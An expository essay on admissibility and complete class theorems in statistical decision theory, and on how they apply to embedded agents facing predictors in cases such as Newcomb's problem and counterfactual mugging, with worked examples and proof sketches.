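# Admissibility and complete class theorems as standards of rationality for embedded agents

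## Decision rules, predictors and policies

Admissibility is a minimal standard for choices under uncertainty. A decision rule is admissible if no other available rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. The idea comes from mathematical statistics, where complete class theorems connect it with Bayesian reasoning. Under certain conditions, every admissible rule maximises expected utility for some probability distribution over those states, and some writers have used this to argue that a rational agent must be a Bayesian. The theorems were developed for an experimenter whose subject matter does not react to her choice of method. They are harder to interpret when the world contains copies of the decision-maker or something that can predict what she will do.

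### Policies and dominance

An inspector must either ship or scrap a machine part without knowing whether it is sound. A *state* is one full description of whatever the agent is uncertain about and does not choose. The two states here are sound and faulty. Before acting, the inspector runs a test and gets an *observation*, pass or fail. The test passes 80% of sound parts and fails 80% of faulty ones. Shipping a sound part has utility 10, shipping a faulty part has utility −10, and scrapping either has utility 0.

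A *policy*, or decision rule, maps each possible observation to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions if the agent randomises. With two observations and two actions, the inspector has four policies that do not randomise. Each has a *payoff vector*, which lists its expected utility in each state. The middle columns of the table show the payoff vectors.

| Policy | Part is sound | Part is faulty | Expected utility if 50% of parts are sound | Expected utility if 90% are sound |
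|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ship | 10 | −10 | 0 | 8 |
| Ship only on a pass | 8 | −2 | 3 | 7 |
| Always scrap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship only on a fail | 2 | −8 | −3 | 1 |

One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every state and strictly better in at least one. Shipping only on a pass dominates shipping only on a fail, by 6 in each state. A policy is *admissible* if no available policy dominates it, and the other three policies in the table are all admissible. A randomised policy can also be dominated. An inspector who tosses a coin to choose between always shipping and always scrapping gets 5 on average if the part is sound and −5 if it is faulty, and shipping only on a pass dominates this policy. An admissible policy may not be sensible. Scrapping everything is admissible even for an inspector who knows that 99% of the parts are sound, because no other policy does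 as well when a part is faulty.

A set of policies is a *complete class* if every policy outside it is dominated by some policy inside it. The three admissible policies in the table form a complete class. All four policies trivially form one too, so a policy can belong to a complete class without being admissible.

Nothing so far has assigned probabilities to the states. A *prior* is a probability distribution over the states before any observation, and a policy is *Bayes-optimal* if it has the highest expected utility under some prior. Always scrapping is Bayes-optimal when the prior probability of a sound part is below 20%, shipping only on a pass when it is between 20% and 80%, and always shipping when it is above 80%. Shipping only on a fail is not Bayes-optimal under any prior.

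In symbols, let θ be a state, x an observation and a an action, and let δ(a | x) be the probability that policy δ gives to action a on observation x. With u for utility, the entry for θ in the policy's payoff vector is

V(θ, δ) = Σₓ P(x | θ) Σₐ δ(a | x) u(θ, a)

and the policy's expected utility under a prior π is the sum of π(θ) V(θ, δ) over all states. Statisticians usually work with losses instead of utilities, and call the loss version of V the risk function. That is the form in Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, who also point out that a Bayes-optimal policy can be inadmissible. A prior may give some state probability zero, for instance, and a policy can then do needlessly badly in that state at no cost in expected utility. If a policy is the only Bayes-optimal one for its prior, this cannot happen.

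### Where the ideas come from

The mathematician Abraham Wald introduced the framework in a 1939 paper that treated hypothesis testing and estimation, the two main problems of statistics at the time, as special cases of a single decision problem. MacTutor's biography *Abraham Wald* credits the paper with definitions of loss, risk, priors, Bayes rules and admissible rules. According to *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021), Wald showed in 1947 that the Bayes-optimal rules form a complete class in many problems. His 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions* describes at length a connection with two-player zero-sum games, according to Harold Freeman's entry *Abraham Wald* in the *International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences* (2008). In the game, the statistician picks a policy and an opponent, Nature, picks the state, and neither sees the other's choice first.

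### Agents inside their environments

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels and look for the presses that score best. Emmy has no such function because she is inside the environment she is trying to improve, and which action she takes is also a fact about that environment.

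Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic", and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls agents "decoupled" if they leave their own policies out of their picture of the environment. Emmy is an *embedded agent*, which means she is part of the world she acts on. Her inputs and outputs do not begin at any clear boundary, and she is too small to hold a complete model of her surroundings. She can reason about and change herself. She is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, so other things in the environment may be able to copy, simulate or predict her.

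Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither program's move causally influences the other's, but the moves must match, so neither program can get 3 or 0.

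A *predictor* is a part of the environment whose behaviour depends on what the agent would do. It need not be a copy of the agent or predict perfectly. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, an AI system deals with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

The inspector's leniency does not change how many parts pass her test, and her policy affects the outcome only through the action it gives for the observation she actually makes. When a predictor is present, the outcome can also depend on what the policy would do on observations that never occur. A *policy-dependent environment* is a function from the agent's whole policy to an outcome.

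### Three cases

Newcomb's problem is the oldest of the standard examples. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in 1969 (Yudkowsky 2010, *Timeless Decision Theory*). An open box contains 1,000, and an opaque box contains either 1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already filled the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left it empty if it predicted two-boxing. If the prediction is always right, one-boxers leave with 1,000,000 and two-boxers with 1,000. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses a predictor that is right 99% of the time, which gives one-boxers 990,000 on average and two-boxers 11,000. However, for any fixed contents of the opaque box, taking both boxes yields 1,000 more, and it is disputed whether the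 contents should count as a state.

In the transparent version, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. The predictor puts 1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the 1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. (In some versions, the predictor instead considers what the agent would do on seeing the second box empty.) A policy now has to cover two possible observations. Against a perfect predictor, every policy that one-boxes on seeing a full box gets 1,000,000, whatever it would do with an empty one. An agent whose policy is to two-box on seeing a full box never sees one, but that part of its policy still determines the outcome, because the predictor foresees this choice and leaves the second box empty. The agent then gets 1,000 if it takes both boxes, or 0 if it takes only the empty one.

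The third case is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A perfect predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for 100. On heads, Omega pays the agent 10,000 if the agent would have paid on tails, and nothing otherwise. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, and knows that Omega is honest. An agent that would pay gets 10,000 on heads and loses 100 on tails, for an expected gain of 4,950 before the toss. An agent that would refuse gets 0 either way. But once the coin has come up tails, an agent that pays loses 100 and gets nothing in return.

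In all three cases the predictor responds only to what the agent does or would do. A decision problem is *extensional* if two agents that act alike always get the same outcome, however they reach their decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a non-extensional problem in which a predictor rewards an agent if and only if its rule is to choose the alphabetically first action. An agent that picks the same action for some other reason gets no reward.

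### Three decision theories

In the version of transparent Newcomb considered here, the agent sees that the second box is full, and in counterfactual mugging the agent has learned that the coin landed tails. The main theories of rational choice divide over the three cases as follows.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb, full box | Counterfactual mugging, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (CDT) | Take both | Take both | Refuse |
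| Evidential (EDT) | Take one | Take both | Refuse |
| Updateless (UDT) | Take one | Take one | Pay |

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) judges an act by what it causes. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the value of an act A as the sum of P(K) u(A, K) over "dependency hypotheses" K, each a complete specification of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what she does. In Newcomb's problem, the act has no effect on the prediction, which has already been made. If p is the probability that the opaque box is full, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so CDT recommends two-boxing for every value of p. Seeing the contents sets p to 1 or 0, so CDT still recommends two-boxing. In counterfactual mugging, paying after tails causes only the loss of 100.

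An agent following *evidential decision theory* (EDT) treats her act as evidence, computing expected utility conditional on the act and on everything she has observed so far. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem is strong evidence that the opaque box is full, so EDT recommends it, provided the agent is not already certain which act she will choose. When she can see that the box is full, her choice gives her no further evidence about the contents, so EDT recommends two-boxing, which is worth 1,001,000 rather than 1,000,000. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz noticed while teaching Newcomb's problem that few of his one-boxing students were evidential theorists in this sense. After some discussion, many of them agreed that their reasons would also have them one-box with transparent boxes. Like CDT, EDT recommends refusing Omega after tails. Proponents of *updateless decision theory* on LessWrong, the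 online forum where much of the discussion of these cases took place, point out that an agent following either theory would nevertheless agree to pay if asked before the coin was tossed.

Wei Dai described *updateless decision theory* in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a LessWrong post that did not yet use the name. Under this theory, an agent should follow the *ex ante optimal* policy, the one with the highest expected utility before any observation, even after an observation that makes it look disadvantageous. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the procedure in two steps. The agent first computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and picks the best one, f\*. When it receives an input X, it returns f\*(X), so the input plays no part in choosing the policy. Dai's original algorithm optimised only the output for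 the input at hand, and a follow-up post in February 2010 extended the optimisation to the whole mapping. An agent using this procedure leaves the 1,000 behind in both versions of Newcomb's problem, even when it can see that the box is full. In the counterfactual mugging, it hands over 100 on tails because the policy of paying was worth 4,950 before the toss. Dai works through the mugging with heads and tails swapped.

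UDT has two close relatives, timeless decision theory and functional decision theory. Yudkowsky developed timeless decision theory at about the same time as UDT. Soares and Fallenstein credit him and Dai with independently reaching the idea behind UDT and timeless decision theory, that an agent weighing its options should consider different outputs of its decision algorithm, wherever that algorithm runs, and not just different movements of its own hardware. Functional decision theory came later. An agent following it considers "which output of their decision function would give rise to the best outcome" (Levinstein and Soares 2020, *Cheating Death in Damascus*). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2017) presents functional decision theory as a successor to timeless decision theory, which conditioned on observations, and as a generalisation of UDT. Functional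 decision theory recommends one-boxing in both versions of Newcomb's problem.

CDT and EDT evaluate single acts given what the agent has observed, while UDT evaluates whole policies using a prior. Admissibility also compares whole policies before any observation, but it requires no prior, so people who disagree about the three cases could perhaps share it as a standard. Applying it requires listing the states and the available policies, and a predictor makes both harder to list. This raises the question of whether "not dominated" can define a rational policy for an agent whose environment responds to the policy itself.

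## How the complete class theorem works

The inspector's three admissible policies are also the only three policies that are Bayes-optimal for some prior. The complete class theorem extends this match to every problem with finitely many states, observations and actions. The proof is short and mostly geometric, but each step relies on a feature of the decision problem that a predictor or a copy of the agent could remove.

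### From an admissible policy to a prior

With n states, a policy's payoff vector is a point in n-dimensional space. The inspector's problem has two states, so each of her policies is a point on a two-dimensional graph, with the payoff for a sound part on the horizontal axis and the payoff for a faulty part on the vertical axis.

Suppose she randomises, following policy δ with probability λ and policy δ′ otherwise. In each state her expected utility is the corresponding average of what the two policies would give her:

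V(θ, λδ + (1 − λ)δ′) = λV(θ, δ) + (1 − λ)V(θ, δ′)

On the graph, the mixtures of two policies fill the line segment between their points. The set S of all available payoff vectors is therefore *convex*, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The inspector's S is a parallelogram with corners at (0, 0), (8, −2), (10, −10) and (2, −8).

Suppose δ\* is an admissible policy with payoff vector s. Let Q be the set of all payoff vectors, available or not, that dominate s. In two dimensions, Q is the quarter-plane above and to the right of s, excluding s itself. Q is convex too, and it does not intersect S because no available policy dominates δ\*.

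A hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) always separates two convex sets that have no point in common. So there is a non-zero vector w, perpendicular to the hyperplane, and a number c such that

w · v ≤ c for every v in S, and w · v ≥ c for every v in Q,

where w · v is the sum of the products wᵢvᵢ. The point s belongs to S, and Q contains points as close to s as one likes, so w · s = c.

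No coordinate of w is negative. If we raise s by 1 in coordinate i and leave the other coordinates unchanged, the new point is in Q, so its product with w is at least c. That product is c + wᵢ, so wᵢ ≥ 0.

Finally, dividing w by the sum of its coordinates gives a vector π with nonnegative entries that sum to 1. So π is a probability distribution over the states, and π · v is the expected utility of a policy with payoff vector v. Since π · v ≤ π · s for every v in S, no available policy has a higher expected utility than δ\* under the prior π, which means that δ\* is Bayes-optimal.

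Often more than one such prior exists, because a hyperplane that touches S at a corner can tilt without cutting into S. The policy of shipping only on a pass sits at (8, −2). The edge from there to (0, 0) is perpendicular to (1, 4), and the edge to (10, −10) is perpendicular to (4, 1). Rescaled to sum to 1, these vectors are the priors on which 20% and 80% of parts are sound, which were the limits of the range where that policy is Bayes-optimal. Every prior in between gives another separating line.

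### What mixing contributes

*Complete Class* (Demski, 2018), a LessWrong post, gives an example with two states and no observations in which the theorem would fail without randomisation. The agent chooses among three acts with payoff vectors (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1). Neither of the other two acts dominates the first, since each is worse in one state. But the first act doesn't maximise expected payoff under any prior. If p is the probability of the first state, the acts' expected payoffs are 2, 10 − 9p and 1 + 9p. The last two add up to 11, so the larger is always at least 5.5.

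An even mixture of the second and third acts is worth (5.5, 5.5), which dominates (2, 2). So does any mixture that gives each of the two acts a probability of at least 1/9. Once the agent can randomise, the admissible policies are exactly the mixtures of (1, 10) and (10, 1), which lie on a line perpendicular to (1, 1). The matching prior therefore gives each state a probability of 50%, and every policy on the line has an expected value of 5.5 under that prior.

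If the safe act had been worth (6, 6), it would have been beyond the line and a corner of S, and it would have had the highest expected utility under a prior of 50%. Mixing eliminates an act only if some gamble among the other acts gives more in every state.

### From a prior to an admissible policy

The converse is easier to prove, provided that the prior gives every state a positive probability. Suppose a policy is Bayes-optimal for such a prior and another policy dominates it. The other policy does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. That state has positive probability, so the other policy has a higher expected utility, which contradicts the first policy's optimality.

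The argument fails if the prior assigns zero probability to some states. Suppose the inspector can also ship the part with a money-back guarantee, and that shipping this way is worth 10 if the part is sound and −15 if it is faulty. An inspector who is certain that all parts are sound will be indifferent between always shipping with the guarantee and always shipping without it. Both are Bayes-optimal for her prior, although shipping without the guarantee dominates shipping with it.

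The proof above shows only that the coordinates of w are not negative, so it does not establish that every admissible policy has a prior that is positive everywhere. Demski originally claimed this stronger result, and a commenter called jessicata replied with a counterexample. In it, a forecaster must state a probability p that a coin will land heads. Her loss is the squared error, (1 − p)² on heads and p² on tails. (The comment swaps the two losses, which does not affect the point.) This loss is *proper* in van Rooyen's sense (*On Experiments*, 2025), meaning that someone who knows the true distribution minimises her expected loss by reporting it.

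A forecast of 0 is admissible because every other forecast does worse on tails. But if a forecaster gives heads a positive probability q, she minimises her expected loss by forecasting q, so 0 is optimal only if q is zero. Demski accepted the correction and edited the post. In the edited theorem, a policy is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for *some* prior. This is still slightly wrong, because a dominated policy can be optimal for a prior that gives some states zero probability.

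The forecaster's problem causes trouble because of the rate at which she can trade loss in one state for loss in the other. If she moves from a forecast of 0 to a forecast of p, her loss on heads falls by 2p − p² and her loss on tails rises by p². For p = 0.1, her loss falls by 0.19 on heads and rises by 0.01 on tails. As p shrinks, the rise becomes an ever smaller fraction of the fall, so some small move lowers her expected loss however little weight she gives to heads.

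With finitely many actions this cannot happen. If the forecaster can choose only among 0, 10%, 20% and so on, the best terms she can get, starting from 0, are the 0.19 for 0.01 just mentioned, and a forecast of 0 is optimal for any q up to 5%. If she can forecast to the nearest 1%, a forecast of 0 is optimal for any q up to 0.5%. In general, when S has finitely many corners, there is a fixed limit on how favourable a trade can be at any admissible point, so a prior can give every state a small positive probability and still make that point optimal. Duanmu and colleagues quote the exact result from a textbook by David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick. If there are finitely many states and the policies are the mixtures of a finite set, every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for a prior that is positive everywhere. This settles the finite case, which Demski had left open, because a policy is then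 admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some everywhere-positive prior.

In 1953, Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and Blackwell proved a slightly weaker result for curved sets of payoff vectors. If S is convex, closed and bounded, every admissible point is a limit of points that are optimal for everywhere-positive priors. For example, the forecast of 0 is the limit of forecasts of 5%, 1%, 0.1% and so on, each optimal for someone who assigns the event that probability.

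### Why the class is complete

We still need to show that the admissible policies form a complete class, which means that every dominated policy is dominated by an admissible one. Suppose a dominated policy has payoff vector s. Among the points of S that are at least as high as s in every coordinate, the one with the largest sum of coordinates is admissible, because a policy that dominated it would have an even larger sum.

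This argument assumes that a largest sum exists. It does if S is bounded and *closed*, meaning that S contains the limit of any converging sequence of its points. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, give a problem in which S is not closed. There is one state, and the agent picks a number d, greater than 0 and at most 1, and loses d. Picking d/2 would always have been better, so every policy is dominated. The set of admissible policies is therefore empty, so it is not a complete class.

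With finitely many states, the separation step does not require S to be closed, so an admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior even if S is missing some of its boundary points. But if S is not closed, there may be no admissible policy.

### Infinitely many states

Statisticians usually deal with infinitely many states, because an unknown length or rate can take any value in a range. Duanmu and Roy point out that the link between admissibility and Bayes-optimality fails even when the state is a point on a line or in ordinary space. The standard example is estimating an unknown mean θ from a single observation x, which is normally distributed around θ with variance 1, where the loss is again the squared error. The obvious policy, reporting x, has an expected loss of 1 whatever θ is. No other policy dominates it, but it is not Bayes-optimal for any prior. Under a normal prior with mean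 0 and variance τ², for instance, the best estimate is xτ²/(1 + τ²), and its expected loss under that prior is τ²/(1 + τ²), which is always less than 1.

Statisticians have widened the idea of Bayes-optimality in several ways to take in policies like this one:

- Reporting x is a *limit of Bayes rules*, because the best estimate approaches x as τ² grows.
- It is *extended Bayes*, which means that for every margin ε > 0 there is some prior under which it comes within ε of the best achievable expected loss. Here the shortfall is 1/(1 + τ²).
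- It is *generalised Bayes*, because Bayes' theorem yields it if one starts from an "improper prior" that spreads its weight evenly over the whole line. Such a prior has infinite total weight, so it is not a probability distribution.

None of these guarantees admissibility. Suppose there are d unknown means and one observation of each. Reporting the observations is still a limit of Bayes rules and still extended Bayes, with a shortfall of d/(1 + τ²). But when d is 3 or more, the James–Stein estimator dominates it by multiplying the observations by 1 − (d − 2)/‖x‖², where ‖x‖² is the sum of their squares. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* notes that other estimators dominate James–Stein in turn. Duanmu and Roy prove that an extended Bayes policy has a weaker property they call extended admissibility, which means that no other policy is better by some fixed margin in every state. James–Stein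 does not contradict this result, because its advantage shrinks towards zero as the true means move away from the origin.

Extra conditions can restore the original theorem. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* proves a version in which the set of states is compact (for a set of numbers, closed and bounded), expected loss varies continuously with the state, and the set of payoff vectors contains its own best edge. The Bayes-optimal policies are then *essentially complete*, which means that for every policy that is not Bayes-optimal, some Bayes-optimal policy does at least as well in every state. The proof is similar to the earlier one, but a payoff vector now has infinitely many entries, so turning the separating hyperplane into a probability distribution requires a further theorem.

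Duanmu and colleagues keep the problem as it is and enlarge the number system. They use nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematical logic that includes *infinitesimals*, positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. They show that a policy is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives every state a positive probability, which may be infinitesimal. The result requires only that expected losses are finite and that the agent can mix policies. The proof applies Blackwell and Girshick's finite theorem to a set in the enlarged number system that contains every ordinary state and to which the rules for finite sets still apply.

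The comparison is only with ordinary policies. In the coin problem, a forecaster who gives heads an infinitesimal probability q would ideally forecast q, but q is not a real number, and the best forecast she can actually make is 0. The result is exact and very general, but it offers less support to the claim that rational agents are Bayesians, because observation could not confirm that anyone's actual degrees of belief are infinitesimal.

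### The theorem as an argument for Bayesianism

Writers on rationality and AI often group the complete class theorem with so-called coherence theorems. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes these as deriving utility maximisation from axioms about an agent's preferences, and gives the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as the classic case. Under that theorem, an agent behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function if it can compare any two lotteries, has no preference cycles, does not reverse its preferences abruptly when probabilities change slightly, and keeps its preference between two lotteries when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Levine expects real agents to be like this partly because competition weeds out agents whose inconsistencies others can exploit.

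Two older arguments rest on such exploitation. In a Dutch book, someone's degrees of belief violate the probability axioms, so a bookmaker can offer her bets that each look fair to her but together guarantee her a loss. In a money pump, someone with cyclic preferences pays for a series of trades that leaves her with the item she started with and less money. Demski thinks that both arguments are useful in practice but do not survive close examination. A person can believe something without being willing to bet on it, and an agent may never meet a bookmaker, so it is unclear why her behavior in a hypothetical series of bets should constrain what she does about the problem in front of her.

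Philosophers also dispute the betting assumption. In *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, Pettigrew (2018) identifies it as Ramsey's Thesis, which is meant to specify the prices an agent is rationally required to pay for bets. According to the objection he discusses, those prices should come from maximising expected utility, which often gives different results. Pettigrew suggests ways to answer the objection, so it may not defeat the Dutch book argument, but that argument still needs a premise that the complete class theorem does not.

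An agent whose policy is not Bayes-optimal for any prior could switch to another policy, in the problem she already faces, and do at least as well in every state and better in some. The theorem therefore doesn't need an exploiter to show that she is irrational. Demski describes this as pointing out the irrationality by helping the agent rather than by taking her money. This is an advantage over the older arguments, and it makes the theorem look like a promising standard for agents who disagree about priors.

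The theorem gives a prior that fits the policy, but the agent need not have that prior in mind. Jessicata makes this criticism in another comment on Demski's post, and applies it both to Bayesianism and to a version of the theorem about groups of people. Jessicata writes that describing an outcome as maximising some weighted sum "is a rationalization rather than the actual generation procedure". Demski replied that he basically agreed.

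The criticism applies even in the simplest cases. An agent who has no opinion about which state is actual might pick the policy with the best worst case. If she is offered two acts with payoffs (1, 10) and (10, 1) in the two states, she mixes them evenly and gets 5.5 in each state, which is Bayes-optimal for a prior of 50%. If the first act is changed to (1, 19), she chooses it with probability 1/3 and gets 7 in each state, and the only prior that fits is 2/3 for the first state. The prior changed because the payoffs did, though she learned nothing new about the states, so it is hard to regard it as her degree of belief. The theorem also does not tell an agent to act on the probabilities she actually has. The inspector who scraps parts that she knows are almost all sound still counts as Bayes-optimal for a prior she does not hold.

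Another objection is that the theorem starts from a number u(θ, a) for each action in each state, so it already assumes that the agent can rank all the outcomes and that expected utility is the right way to evaluate a gamble within a state. Demski tries to remove some of these assumptions. The probabilities of observations are the easiest to remove, because one can split each state until it determines what the agent will observe. A sound part that passes and a sound part that fails then belong to different states. The probabilities used in mixing are harder to remove. Demski suggests in *Complete Class* that the coins an agent tosses could also become part of the state, and sketches how a different representation theorem might then supply the utilities.

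The sketch is incomplete. If dominance means doing at least as well for each result of the coin toss, the even mixture of (1, 10) and (10, 1) no longer dominates (2, 2), because in each original state one result leaves the agent with 1. For the mixture to dominate, the agent has to weigh the two results against each other within each state, and those weights need a justification.

Even then, the agent's preferences must be complete, and they might not be. Someone may have no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and still have none after the Paris employer adds 100 to the salary. She isn't indifferent, because an indifferent person would prefer Paris once it paid more. Someone could try to make her lose money by offering her Rome in exchange for Paris, and then Paris at a lower salary in exchange for Rome. But she can protect herself by never accepting anything she likes less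 than an option she has already turned down. She then keeps the job in Rome without ever acting against her preferences. She avoids dominated outcomes without maximising any expected utility, and the complete class theorem does not apply to her because it assumes a single utility function, which she lacks. The theorem applies to an agent who already has a utility function in each state and can randomise. It shows that unless her policy maximises expected utility under some prior, another policy would give her more utility in some state and no less in any other. It does not show that every agent must maximise expected utility.

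Levine raises the practical problem that the whole approach assumes unlimited computation. The finite theorem ranges over every function from observations to actions. An agent that receives ten yes-or-no signals and chooses between two actions has 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, not counting randomised ones, which is too many for an embedded agent to search.

### A route that starts without a utility function

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, an online post from April 2026, criticises the complete class theorem for assuming a utility function and offers a theorem that derives one. In each scenario, the agent faces a list of actions with known outcome probabilities. The first axiom, consequentialism, is that the agent's choice depends only on this list. The second, reflective stability, applies when the agent must appoint a successor to face one of several scenarios,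 drawn with known probabilities. If some candidate would produce the same outcome probabilities as the agent in every scenario, the agent must appoint that candidate or one that gives the same overall outcome probabilities. The agents that satisfy both axioms are exactly those that maximise expected utility, using further utility functions to break any ties.

This proof also uses a separating hyperplane. In each scenario, there are directions in which the agent could have shifted the outcome probabilities away from those it chose. If one scenario allowed a direction and another allowed its opposite, there would be two succession problems that look identical to the agent but require different choices, which the first axiom rules out. The directions also form a convex set, so a hyperplane separates them from their mirror image. The vector perpendicular to this hyperplane assigns each outcome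 a number, which is its utility. This theorem derives utilities from given probabilities, the reverse of what the complete class theorem does.

It has demanding premises of its own. The agent must be ready for every possible pairing of actions with outcomes, so descriptions of outcomes cannot include the actions. If "I stayed at home" were an outcome, there would have to be a scenario in which going for a walk was certain to produce it. The scenario's probabilities also cannot depend on which successor the agent appoints. A predictor that examined the successor and arranged the scenario accordingly would violate this condition, so embedded agents pose the same difficulty for the new route as for the old one.

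### The assumptions to test

The finite theorem needs, or draws its force from, four assumptions that become doubtful when the environment contains predictors or copies of the agent.

- The states are fixed independently of the policy. The proof compares two policies in the same state and weights that state by the same π(θ) for both. The contents of Newcomb's opaque box may not meet this condition.
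- Mixing acts linearly. A policy that is half δ and half δ′ must earn the average of what the two earn in each state, or S may not be convex. This can fail if a copy of the agent randomises too, or if a predictor reacts to the probabilities themselves.
- The set of payoff vectors is closed. Otherwise there may be an endless series of improvements with no best policy at the end. A predictor that reacts abruptly to a small change in the agent's probabilities could create such a gap.
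- The set of states is restricted. The theorem holds for any finite list of states, but a longer list can make more policies admissible. Shipping only on a fail was the inspector's one dominated policy. Add two states in which the test is wired backwards, so that it fails 80% of sound parts and passes 80% of faulty ones, and that policy becomes admissible as well.

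## What counts as a state when a predictor is present

The complete class theorem compares policies state by state, so its results depend on which states are listed. The inspector's list is uncontroversial, because a part is sound or faulty whatever she does with it. Newcomb's problem has at least two plausible lists, and dominance gives opposite answers depending on which one is used.

### Two descriptions of Newcomb's problem

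If the states are the possible contents of the opaque box, two-boxing is better by 1,000 in each state. It therefore dominates one-boxing, and one-boxing is not Bayes-optimal for any prior over these two states.

If a state is instead a way the contents may depend on the choice, two acts and two possible contents give four states.

| State | What the opaque box would contain | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
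|---|---|---|---|
| Always full | 1,000,000 whatever the agent chooses | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Always empty | Nothing, whatever the agent chooses | 0 | 1,000 |
| Accurate | 1,000,000 only if she one-boxes | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Contrary | 1,000,000 only if she two-boxes | 0 | 1,001,000 |

One-boxing is better by 999,000 in the accurate state, and two-boxing is better in the other three. Neither act dominates the other, so both are admissible, and each must be Bayes-optimal for some prior. Let f, e, a and c be the probabilities of the four states in the order of the table. The expected advantage of one-boxing is

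999,000a − 1,000f − 1,000e − 1,001,000c = 1,000,000(a − c) − 1,000,

because the four probabilities sum to 1. One-boxing is therefore Bayes-optimal exactly when the probability of "accurate" exceeds that of "contrary" by at least 0.001.

If the agent one-boxed, the box would be full with probability f + a. If she two-boxed, it would be full with probability f + c. So a − c is the amount by which leaving the 1,000 behind would raise the probability of the million, and 0.001 is the ratio of the two prizes. The Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs works the same way. Cooperating costs a program 1 and the other's cooperation is worth 2, so cooperating is optimal when the probability that the moves match exceeds the probability that they are opposite by at least 1/2. (Here a and c concern how the other program's move depends on this one's.)

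One-boxers and two-boxers can both accept the theorem and the four-state table, but they disagree about how much probability "accurate" deserves. The predictor's track record does not settle this. A record of 99% fits a prior with a = 0.99 and c = 0.01, which gives the familiar averages of 990,000 and 11,000. It also fits a prior that gives both of these states zero probability. On that prior, each past player's box was full or empty whatever she did, and the predictor was good at giving full boxes to people who went on to one-box. Watching more games would not help, because each player chooses once and nobody sees what her box would have contained if she had chosen differently.

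A policy in this problem is just an act. Policies that cover several observations allow many more kinds of dependence, and the more of these we count as states, the fewer policies dominance can rule out.

### Independence of states from acts

According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the states in an adequate decision table must be independent of the acts. The chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If the states are passing and failing, not studying looks dominant because it is more fun in both. But studying affects whether she passes. Using four states corrects the mistake: she would pass either way, fail either way, pass only if she studied, or pass only if she didn't. Studying is better in the state where she would pass only if she studied, and she has good reason to think that state likely.

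Newcomb's problem is harder because "independent" has several meanings. The same chapter distinguishes logical from probabilistic independence. Two propositions are logically independent if every combination of their truth values is possible, and probabilistically independent if the agent's *credence* (degree of belief) in one stays the same conditional on the other. They are causally independent if neither's truth influences the other's. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the contents of the box are logically and causally independent of the choice but not probabilistically independent of it, since the probability of a full box is 99% given one-boxing and 1% given two-boxing.

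Nozick's argument for two-boxing relies on causal independence. *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) states his dominance principle with the proviso that the choice must make no difference to the factors that determine the payoff. The student's choice violates this proviso. The two-boxer thinks that Newcomb's problem satisfies it, because the predictor filled the box or left it empty before the agent chose.

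The philosopher David Lewis built this requirement into the theory of rational choice. In *Causal decision theory* (1981), he argued that Newcomb's problem shows that this theory needs causal distinctions. His states are the dependency hypotheses mentioned earlier, which specify how the things the agent cares about depend on her acts. Her acts cannot causally influence which dependency hypothesis is true, so it makes sense to hold the hypothesis fixed while comparing them.

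Lewis could therefore accept the four-state table and read each row as a dependency hypothesis. But if the dependence has to be causal, "accurate" and "contrary" both require the choice to affect a prediction the predictor has already made. Lewis would give both rows probability zero, so a − c is zero and two-boxing is better. Deleting those two rows leaves the list of contents, on which two-boxing dominates.

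He also allowed shorter lists than the full set of dependency hypotheses. As *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains, he called a list of states "rich" if, once we know the act and the state, learning the dependency hypothesis would not change the value of the outcome. The contents of the box form a rich list, because a two-boxer who finds a full box gets 1,001,000 whether the dependency hypothesis is "always full" or "contrary". Passing and failing also form a rich list if the student cares only about her result and her free time. To justify a dominance argument, the states must be causally independent of the acts as well as rich.

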